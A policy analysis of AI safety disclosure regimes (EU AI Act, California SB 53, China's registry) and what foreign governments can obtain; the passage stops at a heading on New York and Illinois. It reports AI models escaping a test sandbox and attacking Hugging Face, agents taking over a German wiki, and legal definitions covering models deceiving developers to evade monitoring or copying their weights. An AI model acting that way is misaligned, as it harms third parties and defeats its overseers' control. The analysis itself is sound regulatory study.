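# Confidential and Public AI Safety Disclosures: What Reaches Foreign Governments

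## Mandated AI disclosures, their recipients and what foreign governments want to know

AI safety disclosures are documents in which the companies that build the most capable AI models describe what those models can do, what dangers they pose and what has gone wrong with them. For some years these disclosures were voluntary, but the European Union, several American states and China now require some of this information by law. Companies publish part of it online and give the rest to a public authority, which must keep most of it confidential. Governments elsewhere have an interest in both parts, since people in their countries may use the same models and suffer from the same failures.

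California is the clearest example. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework describes how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at set danger levels, and foreign officials can download it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. One such incident would be a model using deception to get around the company's monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Neither foreign officials nor California residents can obtain these reports. CalMatters (2025) noted that records requests will not produce them, and that even the state legislators who receive them may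 see redacted versions. Cal OES may also share the reports with the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

The incident report is a regulator-held filing, meaning information that a developer must give to a public authority that has a duty to keep it confidential. The safety framework is a public disclosure, meaning information that a developer or regulator publishes, whether or not a law requires it. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci criticizes the EU's AI Act for failing to separate the two, even though publication exposes a company to copying and reverse engineering in a way that a confidential filing does not. For a foreign government (any government outside the jurisdiction whose regulator holds the filing, or a "third country" in EU law), the difference is mostly one of access. It can read a public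 disclosure like anyone else, but it can read a filing only if someone decides to give it access or exposes the filing by mistake.

### The three main recipients

| Recipient | Legal instrument | What developers file | What anyone can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Technical documentation on request; serious-incident reports; for signatories of the Code, a Model Report on each of the most capable models | A summary of the content used for training |
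| Cal OES | SB 53 | Critical safety incident reports; periodic summaries of risk assessments on models in internal use | The safety framework; a transparency report with each new model |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Filings on generative AI services that can influence or mobilise the public | The names of services that have completed filing |

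The European entry in the last column is thin, despite the EU's reputation for regulation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires only one public document, the training summary, which covers data and has little to do with danger. The AI Office must keep anything else it obtains under that article confidential. The safety findings are in the Model Report, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as an account of how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. Signatories to the code must provide this report only for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable general models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

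China's filing duty instead applies to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", in the wording of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). On that wording, a powerful model that a laboratory kept for its own staff would seem to need no filing. SB 53 has a separate reporting duty for such models.

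The table shows that methods, names and summaries tend to become public, while detailed findings about particular models and failures tend to go to the regulator. California's transparency report, which developers often call a system card, is a partial exception because large developers must use it to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

### What a foreign government would ask

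*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says many governments will want confidence that models were properly tested for safety before release, and incident reports when a model causes serious harm inside their borders. A government that regards the developer's home country as a rival will want more than that, and most of what it wants to know falls under four questions.

Foreign governments want to know how capable the models are. A ministry can buy access to released models and run its own tests, but it can't do this with unreleased ones, which may be the ones it worries about. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol together with "an even more capable pre-release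 model". Foreign officials could not have bought access to the pre-release model. The internal-use summaries that go to Cal OES, by default every three months, cover such models.

Foreign governments want to know whether dangerous AI models are contained, meaning that outsiders cannot steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and that the model cannot get out of the systems where its developer runs it. SB 53 requires a safety framework to describe the developer's practices for preventing both, but the best evidence of whether those practices work comes from incidents and near misses.

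Foreign governments want to know whether an incident has reached their territory, but even the regulator may not know. Under California law, an incident report must contain four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The location of the harm is not required. A developer may well mention it, and Cal OES could ask, but a report on an incident in Portugal could be complete and lawful without naming the country.

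Foreign governments want to know whether a rival's developers keep their safety promises. They can see when a promise changes, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. It is much harder to see when a developer breaks a promise without changing the text. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. The finding does not cover how well each company has carried out the commitments it left in place.

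### Three tests for a piece of evidence

Any document or event that bears on these questions can be inadequate for a foreign government because it provides too little information, there is no reason to believe it, or it comes too late.

Legal disclosure duties guarantee limited information. A California Assembly committee analysis observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the published documents and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers may also redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. They must then describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so a careful reader abroad can often learn at least that something is missing. China's registry of generative AI services is among the least informative disclosures, since an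 entry establishes only that a named service completed the procedure. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 services in the registry by the end of 2025.

The confidential files do not hold everything the public ones lack, however, and a foreign government that has never seen one can easily overestimate what they contain. A Californian incident report could fit on half a page. Gauci argues that the AI Act encourages companies to withhold material even from regulators, because it limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" and gives them no quick procedure for settling trade secrecy claims. He is a practising lawyer arguing for reform, and the case he relies on most concerns a credit-scoring firm, so his argument is better read as a warning about the Act's wording than as a report on how AI developers behave.

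It is harder for a foreign government to know whether to believe a disclosure. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, with a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, so a foreign ministry that suspects a false statement cannot sue, nor can it demand the unredacted text. It has to rely on a regulator that can check the statement, which helps little unless the ministry trusts that regulator not to protect its own national champions.

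A company has little reason to invent a story in which its models broke into another firm's servers, so OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is more credible than a reassurance would be. KQED reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, but adds that this does not show that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers have had none. A foreign government that marked countries down for each admitted incident would therefore reward those whose developers disclose less.

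A ministry that wants to know whether a rival's developers keep their promises can wait months for the answer, but one whose hospitals run software under attack from an escaped model has hours or days. The deadlines for reporting to regulators fit the urgent case fairly well. According to BCLP, the European rules allow two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, while California generally allows 15. The information Cal OES shares more widely is adequate for statistics but comes far too late for an emergency. It must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incidents starting in January 2027, so an incident from the law's first weeks in January 2026 would appear about a year later, without the company's name.

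### Five routes out of the regulator's jurisdiction

Publication is the easiest way to inform foreign governments and the only one open to all of them equally. Its drawback is that competitors and criminals can also read whatever a developer publishes for an allied government.

A government can also compel filings by making them a condition of selling in its market. It then receives the information directly, chooses its form and controls the penalties. Developers sometimes offer a voluntary version of this. Google says in its safety framework, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), that it aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The framework does not name the authorities, so Google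 would decide which governments were appropriate, and a government cannot rely on being informed.

The third route is through another government that already holds the file. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets EU regulators share confidential files with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, in which the recipient promises to protect them. California's SB 53 has no equivalent for foreign regulators, but a report could still pass from the state to the US federal government and then to an ally, since the law allows the first transfer and has no clause governing the second. Every such arrangement excludes some states, which may know that others are exchanging safety information without knowing what it is.

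Foreign officials can guess what is in a confidential file from the actions they see a regulator take, and they need nobody's permission to do so. A regulator that has read an alarming file may open an investigation, issue a warning, or send a request for information (a formal demand by the AI Office for documents or answers). Such evidence is often believable, because regulators do not lightly confront large companies, but it gives little detail, since the same investigation might follow from a dangerous model or from late paperwork.

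The last channel is unplanned release, through leaks, lawsuits, employees who speak out, or victims. Hugging Face published an account of the July intrusion on July 16, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI had not planned this release, which gave foreign governments their first public account of the attack but did not name the company whose models were responsible. Governments cannot count on other victims being as alert or forthcoming as Hugging Face.

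### Foreign to whom?

The European Commission can demand files from most of the leading American developers, even though it is a foreign authority to them, because they sell in the EU. The AI Act covers all companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer based outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU, who holds copies of the documentation and deals with the AI Office. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models or order a recall took effect on August 2, 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

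The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory to the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed. They are still subject to the Act if they provide models on the EU market. The duty to report serious incidents with the most capable models comes from Article 55, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance, and it applies to any provider of such a model on that market. But the AI Office cannot count on receiving a Model Report in the Code's format from Meta or a Chinese company.

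Few other governments could do the same. If Chile or Kenya copied the AI Act word for word, a developer that didn't want to comply could decline to sell there and lose little revenue. To compel filings, a government needs a market that developers are unwilling to leave and a regulator able to understand what they send. A state without these depends on the other four routes or on a developer's goodwill.

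The United States is also a third country under this arrangement, even when an American company sends its Model Report to the AI Office. Federal officials can ask the company for a copy, and they can press a domestic firm in ways that Kenya cannot. But to get the report from the Commission, they need a confidentiality arrangement, as any other third country does.

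## What the EU AI Office receives and when it may send it abroad

A confidentiality arrangement with the European Commission is worth having only if the AI Office holds files that a foreign government cannot get elsewhere. The AI Office gets those files from providers under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which are legally binding, and under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which applies to companies that sign it.

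### What providers file

| Document | Who must provide it | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | On request | Nothing |
| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days for signatories | Nothing |
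| Safety framework | Signatories of the safety chapter | Within five business days of confirming it | A summary, under a condition |
| Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | Before the model goes on the market | A summary, under the same condition |
| Training-data summary | All providers of general-purpose models | On publication | The whole document |

Article 53, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date and hand it over on request, so the AI Office has no such file on a model until it asks. Signatories of the Code generally have 14 days to respond, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the computing power used to train it. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their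 evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The figures for parameters and computing power would interest a rival government, because leading developers have mostly stopped publishing them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a safety framework must contain. Much of the framework is a high-level description of procedures, but it also includes a forecast. For each risk that it divides into tiers of severity, a company that signs the code must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and justify the estimate. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A ministry that wants to know when a company expects its models to become much more useful to hackers would learn more from this forecast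 than from a description of today's models.

Signatories must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. This record is the closest thing the European system has to evidence of whether a developer keeps its promises, although the developer writes it. The duty to notify the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention this assessment, so officials may have to ask for it.

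The Model Report is the most detailed of the safety documents. It contains the risk assessment and a description of the model's characteristics, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It also gives the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable and includes any reports from outside evaluators. A developer must submit this report when it places a model on the market, but not for a model that only its own staff use. The framework must take such internal models into account, but the Code appears to require no separate report on them, whereas California requires regular summaries on internal use.

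### What counts as a serious incident

The reporting duty in Article 55 covers "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
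- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change this definition.

The list includes only harms, so an alarming event that hurts nobody may not count. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server and staff delete the copy an hour later. A foreign government would learn a great deal about containment from this, but the event is hard to fit into the definition. The Code partly fills the gap by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft or escape of a model's weights. Companies can also report events that the law may not cover. Hennis (2026) argues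 in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI did so when it reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

If the model had tried to copy its weights and failed, that would be a near miss. Hennis points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses and that the Code mentions them three times, each time as something a signatory must consider in its own risk management. The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss months later, through a revised framework or Model Report, or not at all.

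The Code gives signatories two days to report an infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms in the definition. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report must cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role in it, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

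These reports are much fuller than the short statement California requires. Because they must identify the affected parties, they should usually show whether people in a particular country suffered harm. It is less clear whether a provider must report harm entirely outside the EU. The definition puts no territorial limit on deaths, for instance, but Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and a company could argue that a hospital failure in Peru is not one. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 is little help because it covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices.

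### What anyone can read

Providers of open-source models must also publish a training-data summary. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A foreign government can learn from this list which models may have the most sensitive files.

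The Code also requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their safety framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public version of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. Signatories need not publish a summarised Model Report for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through a full assessment.

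The company first judges whether publication is necessary, although the AI Office could disagree. This matters little for the large American signatories, because California requires them to publish a framework and a transparency report anyway. But if a European developer's revenue is too low for California's framework rule, its summary under the Code may be the only account of its safety testing that a foreign government can get.

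Article 53 also requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give separate documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. A Canadian software firm that sells in the EU could therefore learn more than the Canadian government can find online. The provider may still protect its trade secrets, and the minimum contents listed in Annex XII do not include the results of systemic risk assessments.

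### How Article 78 protects the files

Article 78 restricts what authorities may do with confidential information. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply it to everything that authorities obtain from model providers under those articles, including trade secrets. Samwald and colleagues confirm that it also covers information that signatories send to the AI Office under the Code's safety chapter, so a Model Report is protected even though the Code is voluntary. Article 78 has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* gives the article and those rules the same starting date.

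**Paragraph 1** requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. It lists the interests they must protect:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and investigations;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
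- classified information.

The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of these rules, presents confidentiality as a basis for trust between EU and national authorities. It does not mention authorities outside the EU.

**Paragraph 2** allows authorities to request only the data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A foreign regulator that spends two years negotiating access could therefore find that the AI Office has already deleted the data.

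Paragraph 3 mostly concerns AI systems used by police, border and asylum authorities. Anyone disclosing confidential information about such a system must first consult the national authority that supplied the information and the body using the system, if the disclosure would endanger security. This requirement will rarely affect a Model Report.

Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. The Commission may therefore be able to warn a foreign government about a dangerous model without sending it the file. But the paragraph creates no new duty to warn, so a government cannot demand a warning under it.

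### Who can receive a file under paragraph 5

Only paragraph 5 of Article 78 expressly allows authorities to send confidential information outside the EU. The Commission and the member states "may" do so but don't have to, and a foreign government has no right to insist. Any exchange must meet four conditions.

The exchange must be necessary. The Act does not define the purpose, but the natural reading is that one side or the other must need the exchange for a supervisory task. A regulator investigating a particular model could probably meet this condition, but a ministry that wanted to know how far ahead a competitor was could not.

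Any exchange of information with a foreign government must comply with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. For example, several of the EU's trade agreements restrict a government's power to demand source code, and officials would have to make sure that an exchange did not circumvent those restrictions.

The recipient must be a regulatory authority of a third country, which excludes intelligence services and probably safety institutes. The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States test advanced models, but they cannot give companies orders or fine them for refusing. The Act does not define "regulatory authority", so the Commission could read the term broadly enough to include them, or it could deal with another body in the same country that has regulatory powers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission,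 which enforces consumer protection law, would be a plausible candidate. Parliaments, international organisations and governments that have not set up a regulator do not qualify.

The Cyberspace Administration of China approves AI services and penalises those that break its rules. Oddly, this makes it a better fit for the condition's term "regulatory authority" than the British institute, even though the institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators.

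The Chinese regulator would be much less likely to meet the last condition, a bilateral or multilateral arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The guarantee has to hold under the recipient's own laws. If a parliament can demand a regulator's files, or journalists can obtain them under a freedom-of-information law, the regulator may need an exemption before it can give that guarantee. The arrangement would also have to settle whether the regulator could pass a file to its country's safety institute or intelligence service, which paragraph 5 does not address.

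As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have concluded any such arrangement for AI, though one could exist, since Article 78 does not require the Commission to announce it. The EU has similar arrangements with foreign drug regulators, so inexperience in drafting them is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Paragraph 5 does not require the Commission to inform the developer or obtain its consent before sharing a file. Developers would probably press for notice or consent in any arrangement. Without either, an American company might write a less candid Model Report for fear that it would end up with a regulator the company had never dealt with.

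### What national authorities inside the EU can obtain

The Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, and national authorities see only part of the information it holds. Article 53 lets them, like the AI Office, request technical documentation directly from providers. They receive incident reports only "as appropriate". Under the Code, signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, and the 27 member states do not automatically receive copies.

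The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. If such a system is high-risk, European Parliament and Council rules require its provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to one national authority, the one in the country where the provider or its representative is located. If a Californian company has a representative in Dublin, the Irish authority would receive the information, even if the harm occurred in Athens.

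A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the law can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. If it acts, it must tell the authority about major developments without disclosing confidential information. If an authority is investigating a high-risk system itself and cannot get information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) requires the AI Office to supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents they need for their work, but must request them from the authority that supervises the system.

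A foreign government is therefore unlikely to see a Model Report through a friendly member state. Paragraph 5 allows member states to conclude their own confidentiality arrangements, but the member state would first have to obtain the report from the AI Office.

### The trade-secret criticism

Gauci argues that because the Act does not distinguish publication from confidential filing, companies can use arguments against publication to withhold material from regulators too. Authorities then have to litigate for the right to see documents before they can supervise.

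Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. The company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected, claiming that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a court or supervisory authority, rather than the company, must weigh the claim to secrecy against the right to an explanation in each case. Gauci wants Article 78 to follow the same approach. He would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure facility.

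For general-purpose models, though, the Act distinguishes confidential from public disclosure more clearly than Gauci acknowledges. Under separate clauses of Article 53, authorities receive the technical documentation on request and the public receives the training summary. Article 53(7) requires authorities to protect any trade secrets in what they obtain, a rule that would have little purpose if companies could withhold a document from the AI Office merely because it contained one. The "strictly necessary" test limits what authorities may request, but it does not give the company the final decision on whether a request meets it. Refusing a request also carries a financial risk because, as Hennis notes, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

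Gauci's complaint about the lack of a quick procedure is harder to answer, since a well-funded developer could contest a request for a long time. His reforms would give the AI Office fuller files but would not let anyone new read them. A foreign government would benefit only if the AI Office could share those files or if the evidence in them led the Office to act publicly.

### A request for one Model Report

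Suppose Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating whether a chatbot helps users plan attacks, and asks the Commission for the Model Report on the Google model the chatbot runs on.

Google signed the whole Code, so the AI Office should have the report if the model is on the EU market and poses systemic risk. For a model from Meta, which has not signed, the AI Office might hold only the technical documentation it had requested.

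Ofcom counts as a regulatory authority because it can investigate and fine companies. The Commission could have refused the same request from the AI Security Institute solely because the institute is not one.

Ofcom would then have to show that the exchange was necessary. The Commission would probably ask why Ofcom could not get the information with its own powers, and why Google's published summary was not enough. Ofcom would have a stronger case if it needed something specific, such as the results of a test that the summary mentions but does not report, than if it only wanted to understand the model better.

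Trade law would probably not prevent the exchange. The EU's trade agreement with Britain restricts demands for source code, but a Model Report mainly describes tests and safeguards. Lawyers on both sides would still have to check the annexes for anything more sensitive.

The request would fail for lack of a confidentiality arrangement, unless Britain and the EU have concluded one without announcing it. Negotiating one could easily take longer than Ofcom's investigation. Even with an arrangement, the Commission could decline the request or remove passages that might help someone defeat the model's safeguards or that bear on its own investigations.

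Ofcom might do better to ask Google for the report. Article 78 restricts what authorities do with the files they obtain, but it does not stop a company from sharing its own document, so Google could send it to Ofcom right away.

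## What California, New York and Illinois receive and who may see it

Ofcom would have even less legal basis for obtaining a filing held by California, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the AI Act's paragraph on foreign regulators. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. A foreign government would probably have to go through the US federal government to get a filing from any of these states, unless the developer sent it a copy.

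### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places some duties on every "frontier developer" and others only on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change these definitions.

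The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not require a developer to be based in California, so a French or Chinese company that trained a large enough model could fall within its definition of a developer. However, California would struggle to enforce the law against a company with no business there.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a huge model before it had much revenue would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so. Such a start-up is plausible, because investors can pay for training long before customers do.

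### What developers publish and what they file

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Their safety frameworks must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally.

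SB 53 requires a developer to explain its redactions. It might write, for example, that it cut two paragraphs on how it detects attempts to steal model weights because they would help thieves. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send that text to Cal OES, so a foreign government that obtained every AI filing at Cal OES would still not have the missing paragraphs.

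Besides incident reports, Cal OES receives large developers' summaries on catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of this risk, so a summary's value depends on how much assessing the developer has done.

Both kinds of filing go through a confidential portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can also use it to report incidents, and SB 53 does not require them to live in California. A foreign ministry could presumably use the portal to report an incident, but it would have no right to receive information in return.

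### What counts as a critical safety incident

Any one of four events qualifies:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

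A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

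California doesn't require a report when a leading model's weights are stolen if nobody is hurt, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report the theft within five days. If a chatbot helped someone poison and kill ten people, the death toll would probably be too low to require a report in California, but a single death is enough in Europe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* calls California's threshold a high bar and reports that advocates of regulation want it lowered to cover more of the recent hackings by AI agents.

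The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A foreign defence ministry would like to know what goes wrong when the American military uses these models, but much of that would never reach Cal OES.

The 15-day deadline for reporting to Cal OES starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours. The codified text at Counsel Stack requires this disclosure to go to "an authority", which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate to the incident. The statute does not name Cal OES as the recipient, although National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) presents the 24-hour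 disclosure as a faster report to Cal OES.

This is the only provision in SB 53 under which a foreign authority might receive information directly. If a model endangered patients in Toronto, the developer could arguably meet its duty by calling the Toronto police. But calling the FBI would probably also meet the duty, and Canadian authorities might then receive nothing.

### Who may read a filing at Cal OES

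The state constitution gives the public a right of access to official documents, so the Legislature had to justify exempting the incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public-records law. It said that publication could put people in danger or "compromise the response to an incident". It did not cite trade secrets, which the law mentions elsewhere. This is a good reason not to post a report online, but a much weaker reason not to tell a foreign emergency agency that is dealing with the same incident.

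Before sending an incident report to another American authority, Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They may still send the report if they find such a risk, and they don't have to redact it or get the developer's consent.

SB 53 lists only American recipients for reports. It does not expressly forbid sending one abroad, but a Cal OES official who sent one to the Canadian government would have trouble identifying the legal authority to do so.

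The internal-use summaries, which deal with unreleased models, are even harder to obtain. Cal OES must limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The clause on sending reports to other bodies covers incident reports and reports from employees but not the summaries, so the law does not expressly provide for sharing them even with the federal government.

### The link to Washington

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. The federal government conducts foreign relations and has channels for passing sensitive information to allies. Once a federal agency has an incident report, officials in Washington could share it with an ally the same day. The exemption from California's records law would not protect the federal copy, which would depend on the exemptions in federal law.

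But an ally cannot assume that Washington has the report. California has no duty to send it, and no deadline if it decides to. California and the federal government also have poor relations on this subject. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Gavin Newsom accuses the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight. He is a likely presidential candidate and has reason to say so, but the Los Angeles Times' own reporting in *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) also describes a lack of federal oversight.

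McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general federal duty to report AI safety tests or incidents appears to have replaced it. Developers may still have duties under federal contracts or securities law, as any company may. They also test models with federal agencies under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, has no enforcement mechanism.

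For now, a state may be the only American authority that a developer must tell about a critical safety incident. This could change without an amendment to SB 53, because Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declared its intention to follow the designated standard would then satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by meeting it. The federal standard would not have to require a copy for California, so the federal government could receive reports that the state never sees. This would be simpler for an American ally, which would have only one government to ask.

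SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence contract that barred a developer from discussing a system with outsiders might therefore prevent the developer from reporting an incident to Cal OES.

### The anonymised annual report

Foreign governments will be able to learn something about the filings from the annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the governor. The law does not expressly require publication, but the report's entry in the state's public register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a web link. That entry showed no filing in August 2026, and Cal OES does not appear to have released the first report early.

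Each report will cover the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the last report. It is difficult to keep a company anonymous when so few could be responsible for an incident.

Suppose SB 53 covers eight companies and the report counts four incidents, all involving a model deceiving its developer. With no other information, a foreign ministry would give each company a one-in-eight chance of being behind any particular incident. But suppose OpenAI has said publicly that it filed two incident reports and Anthropic that it filed one. The remaining incident must then belong to one of the other six companies. Two of these have told journalists that they filed nothing, and the ministry has some reason to believe them because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That leaves four companies, each with a one-in-four chance. If the report also specifies that the incident involved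 internal use, and only one of the four is known to rely on an unreleased model for its own work, the ministry can identify the likely company.

The ministry still would not know what the model did or whether it harmed anyone abroad. It would learn little from the three incidents it subtracted, since the companies had already described them. But it would learn that the companies had filed reports on them, which is useful if it wants to know whether developers obey the law.

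A developer could do the same subtraction more accurately because it knows what it filed, and a government on good terms with several developers could ask them. But Cal OES may review incidents that members of the public report, and counting those too would make the result wrong. Cal OES could also protect companies by merging categories. Statistical offices often withhold a figure that describes only a few people or firms, but SB 53 has no such rule. It does require Cal OES to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

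If the total were zero, anonymising it would conceal nothing. A foreign government would learn that Cal OES had reviewed no critical safety incidents at any company, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a year when both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. It should take a zero as evidence that the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, not that the models were under control.

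### How New York and Illinois differ

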